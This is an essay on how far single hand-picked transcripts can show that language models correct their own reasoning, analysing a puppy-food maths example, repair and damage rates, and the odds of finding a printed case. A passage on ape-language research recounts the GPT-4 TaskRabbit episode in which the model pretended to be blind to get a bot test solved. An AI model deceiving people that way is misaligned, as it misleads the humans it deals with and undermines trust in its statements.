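# Using a Single Case to Demonstrate a Model's Self-Correction: The Limits of Qualitative Examples in Evaluating Reasoning Ability

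## What counts as self-correction in a language model?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. It self-corrects when it fixes an error in its own output. Researchers who want to show that a model can do this often print a transcript, the full text the model wrote in answer to one question, in which the model writes that it made a mistake and then changes its approach. *S3C-MATH* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) prints one in which a model interrupts a calculation about dog food to apologise for a mistake. When a paper uses one or a few transcripts to illustrate a behaviour, they make up a case study.

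*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes two examples from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, that point in opposite directions. In the first, the model calculated that a party host would spend $18 on gift bags. When the researchers told it to review its answer and find problems, it wrote that it recognised a mistake and gave the correct answer, $24. In the second, the model correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. Given the same instruction, it again wrote that it had made a mistake. A reader who doesn't check the arithmetic will have trouble telling which response corrected a real mistake.

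### How a model writes an answer

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model takes in the question and everything written so far, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. Ordinary generation never deletes a token, so a model can correct an error partway through an answer only by writing more, and the error stays in the transcript before the correction.

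Two common ways to pick the next token are greedy decoding and sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same question should produce the same text each time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and the temperature setting controls how varied the draws are. With sampling, the same model may answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

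In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Because later tokens depend on those steps, writing them out helps with problems that take several stages, but an early error can also spread into everything after it, as Yan and colleagues note.

### Detecting, locating, repairing

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, splits self-correction into three abilities. Detection is judging whether a solution contains an error. Localization is naming the first wrong step. Correction, in the narrow sense, is producing a new solution that ends in the right answer.

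A model may fail to find an error in a chain of reasoning but still be able to correct it once told where it is. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 chains of reasoning from Google's PaLM 2, on tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, and labelled the first logical error in each. Human annotators with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly about where the errors were. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, gave the right verdict on 52.87% of the chains. When the researchers supplied the true location of the error, performance rose on all five tasks, so the main difficulty for these older models was finding the mistake.

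In Li's test on 500 of the harder problems in GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, GPT-3.5 recognised 137 of its 168 wrong solutions as wrong but repaired only 45. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, repaired 43 of its 148 wrong solutions, although it recognised only 15 as wrong. Li suggests that a model sometimes solves the problem afresh and happens to reach the right answer. Li calculated the detection figures on wrong solutions only, so a model that labelled every solution wrong would have scored 100%. Some of GPT-3.5's apparent skill at detecting errors may therefore be a tendency to label solutions wrong whether or not they are.

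A changed final answer is therefore weak evidence of self-correction in the full sense. The transcript would also have to show the model identifying the actual error and correcting it.

### Who starts the review, and who supplies the information

In spontaneous self-correction, a model finds and fixes its own error within one answer, with no prompt, tool or second model triggering the correction. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) defines this as a single draw from π(· | x), where x is the question, the only input, and π is the model's probability distribution over responses. The draw contains some reasoning o₁, a marker where the correction begins, and revised reasoning o₂.

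In prompted self-correction, the model finishes an answer y₀, and the researcher then gives it the question x, that answer and an instruction r to review it. The revised answer is a draw from π(· | x, y₀, r). In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) gave 11 models five different review instructions on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, while holding their first answers fixed. All five instructions lowered average accuracy. The neutral wording lowered it least, and wordings that pushed the models to switch answers made them change more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Results from prompted review therefore depend partly on the prompt, and they do not automatically apply to what a model does unprompted. *AI Awareness* (2025) also distinguishes prompted from spontaneous self-correction, and it counts as spontaneous the "aha moments" made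 famous by an example from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Self-correction also varies in where the information comes from. Huang and colleagues call it intrinsic self-correction when the model has only its own resources. In other cases, the model gets outside feedback, such as an error message from a compiler, a search result, a comment from a person or another model, or the answer key.

Even minimal outside feedback changes the task. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), the researchers told models only whether their first answer was right or wrong. All five models scored between 1.1 and 7.4 percentage points higher than when they reviewed their work unaided. Much of the gain came from keeping correct answers, which the models did at least 97% of the time when told they were right. When told they were wrong, they often still failed to reach the right answer.

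### What can happen to an answer

Compare the first answer a model reaches with its final one, and there are four possible outcomes. A wrong answer becomes right, a right answer becomes wrong, a right answer stays right, or a wrong answer stays wrong (possibly by turning into a different wrong answer). Two rates summarise them. The repair rate is the share of wrong first answers that the model puts right. The damage rate is the share of right first answers that it spoils. If a is the accuracy of the first answers, then

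change in accuracy = (1 − a) × repair rate − a × damage rate.

The starting accuracy matters a great deal here, as three of Zhang's results for prompted review show.

| Model and test | Stayed right | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Stayed wrong | Repair rate | Damage rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 186 | 44 | 381 | 708 | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
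| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 1,005 | 44 | 130 | 140 | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 2,762 | 159 | 122 | 227 | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |

The two Llama models have the same repair rate. The smaller one spoils its right answers more than three times as often, but it gains 25.5 points while the larger one loses ground, because the smaller model started at 17% and had few right answers to spoil, whereas the larger one started at 89%. A score of 17% is well below what Llama-3.1-8B usually gets on GSM8K. Zhang warns that token limits and answer extraction can distort such counts, so some of the 381 repairs may have fixed the format and not the reasoning. Review made the model in the bottom row worse, but someone looking for examples of successful correction could still find 122 transcripts from it.

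Spontaneous corrections can be counted in the same way if the first answer is defined within continuous text. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese picture puzzles, defines it as the first candidate that the model explicitly prefers and then checks. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of 101 wrong first answers under this rule and changed 6 of 101 right ones to wrong ones. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected 3 of 99, excluding one near-identical phrase, and made no net gain. The rule also selects an unusual set of transcripts. ByteDance's Doubao had an identifiable first answer on 132 puzzles and finally answered 86.4% of those correctly, compared with 41.2% of the whole set.

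### The dispute over prompted review

Most of the debate about whether models can correct themselves has been about prompted self-correction. By 2023, several groups had reported large gains from asking a model to critique and revise its work. Huang and colleagues reran some of these methods and found that the gains depended on the answer key. The earlier procedure stopped the review as soon as the answer was correct, so the model could never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Under that procedure, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, its accuracy fell to 74.7% after two rounds. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on a sample of 200 questions, and Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5%.

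They had two further objections, and both still apply to new work. The first is that review can seem to help when the prompt for the first answer was unclear. In a task where the model must write a text using a list of given concepts, review appeared to raise coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%, but the original prompt lacked a clear instruction to use all of them. With that instruction added, the first attempt reached 81.8%, and review lowered coverage to 75.1%. The second objection is that review takes several calls to the model, so it should be compared with another use of the same number of calls, such as sampling several answers and taking the most common one. On GSM8K, debate between copies of a model, a relative of self-review, scored 83.0% with nine responses, while a simple vote over nine scored 88.2%.

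In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) then surveyed work up to May 2024. They found no major study that showed a prompted model successfully correcting itself on general tasks under fair conditions, which for them meant no answer key and a first answer that was already the model's best effort. Correction did work with reliable outside feedback, and after fine-tuning (further training), often on more than 100,000 examples. It also worked on tasks where checking is much easier than solving, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check the names one at a time. Kamoi and colleagues identified feedback as the bottleneck, because models could use good criticism but struggled to produce it about their own work. In a later addition, they pointed to o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning (training that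 rewards good results) to recognise and fix its mistakes as it reasons.

Newer models can sometimes correct their own errors without outside feedback, contrary to the earlier blanket negative verdict. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested this with models from four companies on six benchmarks. They found the clearest gains on satisfiability problems, where the model must set variables to true or false so that every clause of a logical formula holds. Solutions to these problems are hard to find but easy to check. Having the models review their answers removed about 66% of the errors on average, raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 75.6% to 93.6%, and hardly ever made a right answer wrong. These results support the idea that self-correction works where checking is easy. They do not settle Huang and colleagues' objections, because the review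 prompt told the models to check each clause in turn while the first prompt did not, and the study did not compare review with voting over several samples.

Results on other tasks were more mixed. On 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved its score from 11.0% to 13.5%. The percentages work out to 22 answers changed from wrong to right and 17 of the 22 originally right answers changed to wrong, which looks to me more like guessing again than correcting. In the word game Codenames, the same model replaced its first clue 98.7% of the time, and its score fell.

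The effect of review still varies among current models. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether models can tell when a flawed simulator undermines a research recommendation. Review led OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to correct 31 choices and introduce 10 new errors, and GPT-5.6 Terra to correct 17 and introduce 15. Among the open-weight models that Zhang tested, review lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K.

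### Four claims

Someone who publishes a single transcript of self-correction may be making any of four claims. The first and most modest is that, on this question and in this run, the model wrote something wrong, identified it and corrected it. The second, bolder claim is that the model does this frequently. The third is that the written correction improved the answer. The fourth is that a particular training method produced the behaviour. Yan and colleagues presented their dog-food transcript as a demonstration of an ability "generated by our method", which makes the first and fourth claims and leaves the reader to assume the second and third.

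## What does one published self-correction transcript show, line by line?

The dog-food transcript that Yan and colleagues published comes from a model they trained to interrupt itself. Much of the transcript follows a pattern in the model's training examples.

### How the researchers made the training examples

They started from MetaMathQA, a collection of 395,000 maths questions with step-by-step solutions, and turned many of the solutions into examples of a mistake followed by a correction. To get the mistakes, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, on four fifths of the collection and had it continue solutions from the remaining fifth, then rotated the fifths until they had covered everything. They split the collection this way because a model tends to reproduce solutions it has already trained on, which makes its errors less varied. At each point in a solution, the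 model wrote several candidates for the next step at a high temperature.

To decide whether a candidate step was wrong, the researchers had the model continue from it 16 times. They labelled the step correct if at least one continuation reached the correct answer, and wrong otherwise.

The rule doesn't check the step itself, so it can label a correct step as a mistake. If the model has probability p of solving the problem from a correct step, and the attempts are independent, all 16 fail with probability (1 − p)¹⁶. That is about 1 in 65,000 when p is 50%, 2.8% when p is 20%, and 44% when p is 5%. So on problems that were hard for the small model, some correct steps were probably labelled as mistakes, and training on those examples would teach a model to apologise for correct work.

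Each finished example begins with correct steps from the original solution, followed by one wrong step. The words "Sorry, I made a mistake" come next, then a reflection on what went wrong, advice on how to fix it, the correct step and the rest of the original solution. A larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, wrote the reflection and the advice. Its prompt included both the wrong step and the correct one, so it didn't have to find the error. The prompt's instructions were to play a student reflecting on a mistake and not to answer the question directly.

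Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to write the text in its training examples. To avoid teaching the mistakes, Yan and colleagues masked the wrong steps, so the model read them but wasn't trained to write them, as it was with the apology, the explanation and the correct step. The researchers made 532,000 of these examples and mixed them with the 395,000 ordinary ones, so 57% of the final set contained an apology. In the ordinary fine-tuning datasets that *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) examined, the median number of correction markers was zero.

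### The puppy problem

The case study uses a question from the GSM8K test set. Cecilia's new puppy needs 1 cup of food a day for the first 180 days and 2 cups a day for the rest of its life. A bag holds 110 cups. How many bags will Cecilia use in the first year?

After the first 180 days, 185 days of the year remain. The puppy therefore eats 180 + 2 × 185 = 550 cups, which is exactly 5 bags.

Yan and colleagues printed answers from two versions of DeepSeekMath, an open mathematics model. They had trained one on MetaMathQA alone and the other on the mixture with corrections. Both versions worked out 180 cups for the first period, then multiplied 2 cups by 365 days to get 730. That is 360 cups too many, because it includes 2 cups a day for the 180 days the first step had already covered. The version trained on MetaMathQA alone added the figures to get 910 cups, divided by 110 and rounded 8.27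 up to 9 bags. The version trained on corrections stopped after the 730 and apologised.

| What the second model wrote | Check |
|---|---|
| 1 cup × 180 days = 180 cups | Correct |
| 2 cups × 365 days = 730 cups | Wrong, since only 185 days of the year remain |
| "Sorry, I made a mistake" | True, and it comes straight after the wrong step |
| It had assumed the rest of the puppy's life was 365 days | Picks out the wrong number, but not why it is wrong |
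| According to the problem, the rest of its life is not just 365 days | False, since the problem gives no lifespan |
| It should have used a variable for the days the puppy lives after day 180 | Would not answer a question about the first year |
| 2 cups × (365 − 180) days = 370 cups | Correct, and contains no variable |
| 180 + 370 = 550 cups, and 550 ÷ 110 = 5 bags | Correct |

### The explanation does not match the repair

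If n is the number of days the puppy lives after the first 180, following the model's own advice means Cecilia needs (180 + 2n) ÷ 110 bags, which can't be calculated without knowing the dog's lifespan. If the dog lives another ten years, the answer is 68 bags. The calculation needed the number of days in one year minus the 180 already counted. The model used that number in its updated step, although its explanation never mentioned that the question stops after a year or that it had counted some days twice.

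The model did well on the three abilities that Li distinguishes. It detected an error, located the right step and produced a correct solution. It also identified the right number, 365, but gave the wrong reason, which a grader who checks only the final answer would not notice.

The training data are a likely source of the mismatch. The correct step in each example came from MetaMathQA. Llama-3-70B-Instruct then wrote an explanation to go between the wrong step and the correct one, with instructions not to reveal the answer. The procedure that Yan and colleagues describe includes no check that the correct step follows from the explanation.

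In the training example that Yan and colleagues print, the reflection only loosely matches the error. Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet, her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give twice as much as her parents. In the wrong step, the grandparents give $15. The reflection correctly identifies a misunderstanding about the amounts, but then advises adding the parents' money before the grandparents' money, although the order doesn't affect the total. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the reflections still needs examining.

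### How much is the apology worth?

The phrases "Sorry, I made a mistake" and "Here is the updated step" appear word for word in both the wallet example and the puppy answer, with the same kind of material between them. A model with this training would probably use these phrases for any correction, good or bad, so they are poor evidence that the model recognised anything.

The position of the apology is better evidence, because the apology could have come after the first step, which was correct, or not at all. Training also favors placing it correctly. In most of the data, an apology follows a wrong step and an ordinary next step follows a correct one, so predicting the text well requires distinguishing wrong steps from correct ones.

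However, a model trained on mistakes sampled at a high temperature could learn to flag garbled steps while missing sensible-looking ones. In *LEMMA*, which presents a rival method for training self-correction, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that nonsensical output from Llama-3-8B became more common as the temperature rose and was generally absent under greedy decoding. In this case, DeepSeekMath also learned from mistakes made by a different model, Llama-3-8B. The puppy answer counts in the method's favour, since 2 × 365 is a plausible misreading and the model stopped even though the error was its own.

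There is also good evidence that training on mistakes and corrections can work. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on artificial school-maths problems. They inserted wrong steps into the solutions, each followed by a special token meaning "go back" and then another attempt. On one set of hard problems, accuracy rose from 78% with error-free training text to 94% with the same amount of text containing many errors. Training on errors did not lead the models to make many of their own. With an error rate of 20% in the training data, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Masking the errors was unnecessary. Light fine-tuning of a model that had seen only correct solutions did not teach the skill, but full fine-tuning on enough examples did.

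Two details bear on the puppy transcript. The corrections in this experiment contained no explanations, so a model can learn to repair a step without learning to explain the error. Ye and colleagues also tested models trained only on correct solutions. When such a model began a step it could not yet compute, a simple classifier applied to its internal state detected the problem about 60% of the time.

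The puppy model may have detected internally that 730 was wrong and then produced a bad account of why. Or it may have produced an apology in response to some weak cue, tried the step again and got it right. The printed text is consistent with both possibilities. Still, the faulty explanation suggests that the repair didn't depend on it. *ReflectEvo* (2025) found that in the small models it studied, even a slight error in a reflection could lead to another wrong answer. Here the advice was useless, but the next line was correct. Settling the question would require changing the explanation and seeing whether the repair changed too.

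*FoE* (2026) describes the opposite fault, fake correction, in which the model edits the text on the surface but continues with the same faulty logic. Jiang, Dong and colleagues inserted prompts signalling an error into the reasoning of Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. While the model was still on its first solution, 67.1% of its responses were true corrections and 32.4% were fake. The puppy answer contains a true correction by this definition, because the figure changes from 730 to 370 and the later steps use the new figure. The rates don't apply to it, since those corrections were prompted.

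### The same check on newer transcripts

The mismatch in the 2024 paper also appears in a later one. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) introduces a newer training method and prints several corrections by models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The corrections vary a lot in quality, though all three described here end in the right answer.

In the best example, a concertgoer has reported an audience of 48, which overstates the true number by 20%. The model takes 20% off 48, gets 38.4 and writes that an audience can't include a fraction of a person. It then applies the 20% to the true number x, solves 1.2x = 48 and answers 40. The model's explanation of its error is correct, and the new equation follows from it.

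Another transcript concerns a custodian who must clean 80 classrooms at 15 minutes each over five 8-hour days. The work takes 20 of the 40 hours, or 50%. The model divided by the hours in a single day and got 250%. Its output identified this result as impossible, but twice attributed the error to the multiplication by 100 before identifying the omission of the other four days. The paper describes the model as locating its error and reasoning about the source, but only the last attempt fits that description.

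In the oddest case, the task is to find the largest possible value of a² + b² + c² + d² when the four numbers are non-negative and add up to 1. The answer is 1, reached only when one number is 1 and the rest are 0. The model got an upper limit of 1 by misapplying an inequality that gives a minimum. It then tried four equal numbers, got 1/4, labeled that step incorrect and gave the upper limit as its answer. It never showed that any numbers reach the limit. The paper describes the model as identifying the mistake and recovering the correct maximum. The answer is correct, but the transcript contains no valid argument for it.

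### What the printed example leaves out

Yan and colleagues present the puppy problem as an illustration after reporting benchmark results for six base models, so their case doesn't rest on it alone. They also deserve credit for printing the full answer, including its odd explanation, next to the comparison model's answer, so that readers can check it.

The paper does not explain how this problem was chosen from the 1,319 in the GSM8K test set. It also does not report how often the trained model corrects itself, or how many of its corrections end in another wrong answer. Readers can't tell how often the model apologises for a correct step, or how often it then changes a correct answer to a wrong one. The example also comes from only one of the six base models.

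When a model wrongly rejects a correct answer, the transcript can look like a successful self-correction until someone checks the arithmetic. In a problem that *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* uses to compare methods, each of 11 footballers must pass the ball to each of the other 10 three times, which makes 330 passes. A model trained with LEMMA first got 165. It checked its work and reached 330, then wrote "Wait a second", decided that the new figure was inconsistent with the old one and went back to 165. The paper includes this transcript to show a weakness of LEMMA, a competing method, and someone promoting LEMMA would be unlikely to choose it.

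The same paper reports one of the counts that the puppy example lacks, the share of incorrect steps that a model flags. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base, models trained by four methods flagged between 33.2% and 54.6% of their incorrect steps. The two methods that caught the most errors, LEMMA and S²R, had the lowest accuracy on both GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The paper suggests that such models may follow correction templates when there is no error to fix. Measuring the false-alarm rate would test this directly. The comparison did not include the S3C-Math models, so it shows only that it is reasonable to worry about the same problem in them.

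Even a real gain from this kind of training does not have to come from corrections. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on solutions with varying amounts of reflection. Training on more reflection raised accuracy by about 4 points, of which 3.75 came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later changes.

### Two similar opening steps

In the puppy problem, the two models write almost the same first two steps. From this, Yan and colleagues also conclude that the new training largely preserves what the model learned from the original data.

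The similarity makes the pair of answers more useful than a single transcript. Two models with the same base reach the same wrong number, and only the one trained on corrections fixes it. This is decent evidence that the training produced the apology, an expected result after half a million examples of it.

The example is much weaker evidence that the rest of the model's behaviour stayed the same. Both models had trained on the same 395,000 ordinary solutions, and MetaMathQA draws its questions partly from the GSM8K training set, so similar openings on a GSM8K problem are unsurprising. Even here the wording differs slightly, as one model's first step says that Cecilia "will feed" the puppy and the other's says that she "will need to feed" it. One of the two steps they share is the mistake, so part of what the training preserved in this example is an error.

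A proper check would be to run both models on the whole test set and count the questions that only the comparison model gets right. Averages can hide such losses, but on Mathematics, one of the paper's four benchmarks, even the average single-attempt score was lower for two of the six base models after training with the corrections.

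## What can a hand-picked example prove, and what can it not?

The puppy transcript is one of 1,319 that the model wrote for the GSM8K test set. With that many transcripts to search, a researcher will usually find a good example even of very rare behaviour.

### The chance of finding one to print

Suppose a model writes a convincing self-correction in a fraction p of its transcripts, and a researcher has N of them. Each transcript lacks a correction with probability 1 − p. If the transcripts are independent, all N lack one with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of finding at least one to print is

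1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If a model corrects itself in 0.1% of its answers, a search through its answers to the 1,319 GSM8K problems has a 73% chance of finding at least one example. At a rate of 0.23%, or about one answer in 435, the chance is 95%. As a rule of thumb, the chance reaches about 95% when the number of answers searched is 3/p, where p is the rate of self-correction.

N is often larger than the test set. A team that runs six models on GSM8K has 7,914 transcripts, so even a rate of 0.01% gives a 55% chance of at least one example. Trying several prompts or training versions also increases N.

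Real questions differ in how likely they are to prompt a correction. If the average rate is still p, this variation can only raise the chance of finding an example. Dependence between transcripts can lower that chance, because ten near-identical answers to one question are not ten independent attempts.

None of this requires bad faith. An author who wants to illustrate a behaviour will naturally look for a clear instance of it.

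### How far an example should move the odds

Suppose a reader knows that a model corrects itself in either 10% or 0.5% of its transcripts and considers the two rates equally likely. By Bayes' theorem, the reader should multiply those even odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the rate is 10% divided by its probability if the rate is 0.5%.

If someone draws one transcript at random and it contains a correction, the likelihood ratio is 10% ÷ 0.5% = 20. Odds that started even become 20 to 1, so the reader should be about 95% confident in the higher rate.

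If a researcher searches all 1,319 transcripts and prints a success, the reader learns only that there was at least one. That was practically certain if the success rate was 10%, and 99.87% likely if it was 0.5%. A reader who considered the two rates equally likely beforehand should therefore raise the probability of the 10% rate only from 50% to 50.03%.

| Transcripts searched | Chance of an example at a 10% rate | Chance of an example at a 0.5% rate | Likelihood ratio |
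|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% | 20 |
| 10 | 65.1% | 4.9% | 13.3 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 39.4% | 2.5 |
| 1,319 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 1.001 |

The printed transcript could be word for word the same in every row.

A researcher can restore much of the lost information by reporting how many transcripts they read before finding the example. Suppose someone reads transcripts in random order and finds the first correction in the 31st. A model with a 10% rate would usually have produced one sooner, and the evidence now very slightly favours the 0.5% rate.

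The calculation treats all corrections as equally good. The researcher would have about 132 to choose from at the 10% rate and about 7 at the 0.5% rate, so the best of the larger group will probably be better. An unusually impressive transcript is therefore some evidence of a higher rate, but nobody can tell how strong that evidence is without knowing how much the corrections vary in quality.

When more than two rates are possible, even a randomly drawn success reveals little about how often a model corrects itself. The standard exact 95% confidence interval for one success in one trial runs from 2.5% to 100%. A rate of 0.5% therefore looks unlikely, but the model could correct itself in 3% of transcripts or in 90%.

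### Could luck produce the same transcript?

Suppose a model cannot tell right steps from wrong ones. It writes four steps per solution, apologises at random after 1 step in 100, and tries that step again. 10% of its solutions contain one wrong step, and a second try gets the step right half the time.

By chance, this model will make a wrong step, apologise and replace it with a correct one in 0.05% of transcripts (10% × 1% × 50%). Over the 1,319 GSM8K problems, the chance of at least one such transcript is 48%. With six such models, it is 98%. In one run through the test set, each model would also apologise for about 51 correct steps, but a reader shown only the one good transcript would not see those apologies.

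These numbers are invented, and the S3C-Math models probably do better, because their training examples mostly place the apology after a real mistake. But a reader can check hand-picked examples in general the same way, by estimating how often the dull explanation would produce an example this good and multiplying by the number of transcripts searched. If the result is far below one, the example is strong evidence even though someone went looking for it.

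The explanation that comes with a correction matters partly because a model that redoes a step at random will sometimes get it right, but will rarely also give the correct reason why the first attempt failed. By this standard, the concert transcript is better evidence than the puppy transcript, because only the concert transcript includes a correct explanation of the error.

### What it means for a model to be able to do something

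When people say that a model can correct itself, they normally mean more than that it did so once. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". They count a model as trying when the task is the best explanation of its output, without assuming that the model has intentions.

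Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If Kevin correctly identifies one forgery, he may have guessed. They also imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM could produce any transcript, including a perfect self-correction, though almost no claim about what it can do would be true. They use this to explain why researchers treat cherry-picked examples as weaker evidence.

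Reliable success doesn't prove an ability either, because it can have another cause. Kevin might have memorised the labels on these vases. Or a user might tell a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then ask for 23 + 34. The model would give the right answer without doing the addition.

Harding and Sharadin's test is to change the input in ways that should matter and in ways that shouldn't. If the model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, and replacing "+" with "plus" should not. For self-correction, a researcher could correct the flagged step and see whether the apology disappears, then reword the original mistake and see whether the apology stays.

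Harding and Sharadin's account is also a reason not to conclude too quickly that a model lacks an ability. They count a model as able if it succeeds reliably under some set of conditions, such as a particular prompt or sampling method. A model that corrects itself in 0.5% of transcripts under one prompt might do so far more often under another.

Newer technical papers use similar definitions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability using a score m for the behaviour on one question with one prompt. The capability is present if the average of m over many questions and prompts stays well above a baseline τ, and if small changes of wording don't matter. A single transcript supplies only one value of m, so it can't show that either condition is met.

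*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts questions by the probability that the model solves them. It treats a probability close to zero as practical impossibility and one above a threshold δ as stable capability, which separates real ability from "lucky guesses". One success makes practical impossibility very unlikely, but it can't show that the probability is above δ. A single wrong answer is also inconclusive. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls it "an observation rather than a diagnosis", because it may come from unstable generation, ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads the answer.

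### Washoe and the "water bird"

Researchers who tried to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s relied heavily on striking examples. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute, compare that work with recent research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want.

The most famous example came from Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have signed "water" for the water and then "bird" for the bird. She could make 17,424 ordered pairs from her signs, and an observer who writes down only the impressive ones cannot know how many meaningless pairs she produced.

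The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would learn language. He recorded every interaction between Nim and his trainers and counted the signs. The videos showed the trainers prompting Nim for the right signs without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, with no grammatical structure. Funding for ape language research collapsed after Terrace published the results.

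Terrace's records showed how often the behaviour occurred and what the humans had done to bring it about, both of which the anecdotes had left out. Summerfield and colleagues find that the human role is also often missing from a well-known story about GPT-4, in which the model tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. Retellings often omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. A transcript of supposedly spontaneous self-correction needs the same scrutiny, because if a paper prints only the answer, readers can't see whether the model was told to check its work.

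Summerfield and colleagues think printed examples help readers judge a behaviour for themselves, but recommend also reporting how often it occurred and under what circumstances. To the objection that anecdotes are enough when the concern is a worst case, they reply that a tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out may be cheating or may have misjudged one ball, and only a pattern can distinguish the two. That is a good reply for anyone who wants to predict what the player will do next, but the call was wrong in either case.

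Researchers have also underestimated animals. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* recounts how a desire for rigour and a fear of treating animals as people led many scientists to deny complex mental abilities that later research found in primates, crows, octopuses and even honey bees. Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, calls it the "mimicry trap" when people accept that a performance happened but refuse to count it as evidence, by calling it imitation or surface patterning. Gilestro's examples include the eighteenth-century reception of the poet Phillis Wheatley and current debates about language models.

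A hand-picked success doesn't justify that kind of dismissal either. It barely changes the odds between a 10% rate and a 0.5% rate, so it gives a reader no reason to favour the lower one. Terrace reached his negative conclusion about Nim by counting, and the count could have come out in Nim's favour.

### Two views of demonstrations

In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Samuel Bowman (2023) reproduces drawings of a unicorn that an early version of GPT-4 made by writing graphics code, although the model had not been trained on images. Bowman first cites the drawings as evidence that models can "at least sometimes" describe how to draw new objects. Later in the paper, Bowman uses the same drawings as an example of a demonstration that may be cherry-picked and is not strong evidence that a model can do a task in general.

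The two claims are consistent, because one case is enough to show that something happens "at least sometimes". Bowman doubts the broader claim because a model can memorise particular examples or strategies from its training data without learning the reasoning that would make them work reliably. Bowman is just as wary of isolated failures, since a model that fails at a task often succeeds once someone rewords the request.

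Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University, advocates arguing by demonstration. *Two Kinds of Recall* (Goldberg, 2023) is about recall, the share of the right answers that a system finds. Goldberg argues that a neural network may recognise a fact in many different phrasings and still miss many instances of a single simple phrasing, and that standard tests don't measure this failure.

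Goldberg collected 5,000 Wikipedia sentences that state where someone was educated, all with the same grammatical pattern, and asked a popular question-answering model who was educated. The model returned no answer for 611 of them, including "Evans was educated at Haverford College."

A major conference rejected the paper. One reviewer objected to "anecdotal evidence and cherry-picked examples", and another asked whether the conclusion would be the same if the model had failed on only 200 sentences, or 20. Goldberg published the reviews with replies, arguing that the experiment was meant to convince people that the problem exists, and that the exact number of failures didn't matter for that purpose.

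Goldberg is right about the main claim. Twenty clear failures would also show that the problem exists and that existing tests had missed it. They would matter much less to someone deciding whether to use the model, though, because 20 failures in 5,000 is 0.4%, while 611 is 12%. Goldberg also claims that the pattern holds for nearly every phrasing he tried, but he gives full counts for only two and asks readers to trust him on the rest. Because this claim is about frequency, the reviewers had reason to want the numbers.

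The defence doesn't apply well to papers on self-correction. Goldberg wanted to draw attention to something nobody was measuring. A paper that introduces a training method usually claims that the method makes models better, and a demonstration can't show that they improve on average.

### When one case is enough

One genuine correction proves that a model has corrected itself at least once. To confirm that the correction is genuine, a reader has to check that the original step was wrong, that the new one is right and that nobody supplied the answer. The proof doesn't require statistics or depend on how many transcripts the researcher searched.

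One case can refute a universal claim. For example, a single verified repair would disprove the claim that a language model never repairs its own reasoning without outside help. Few serious researchers make claims that strong. Even Huang and colleagues, who titled their paper "Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet", based their case on average accuracy, so another success would not refute them.

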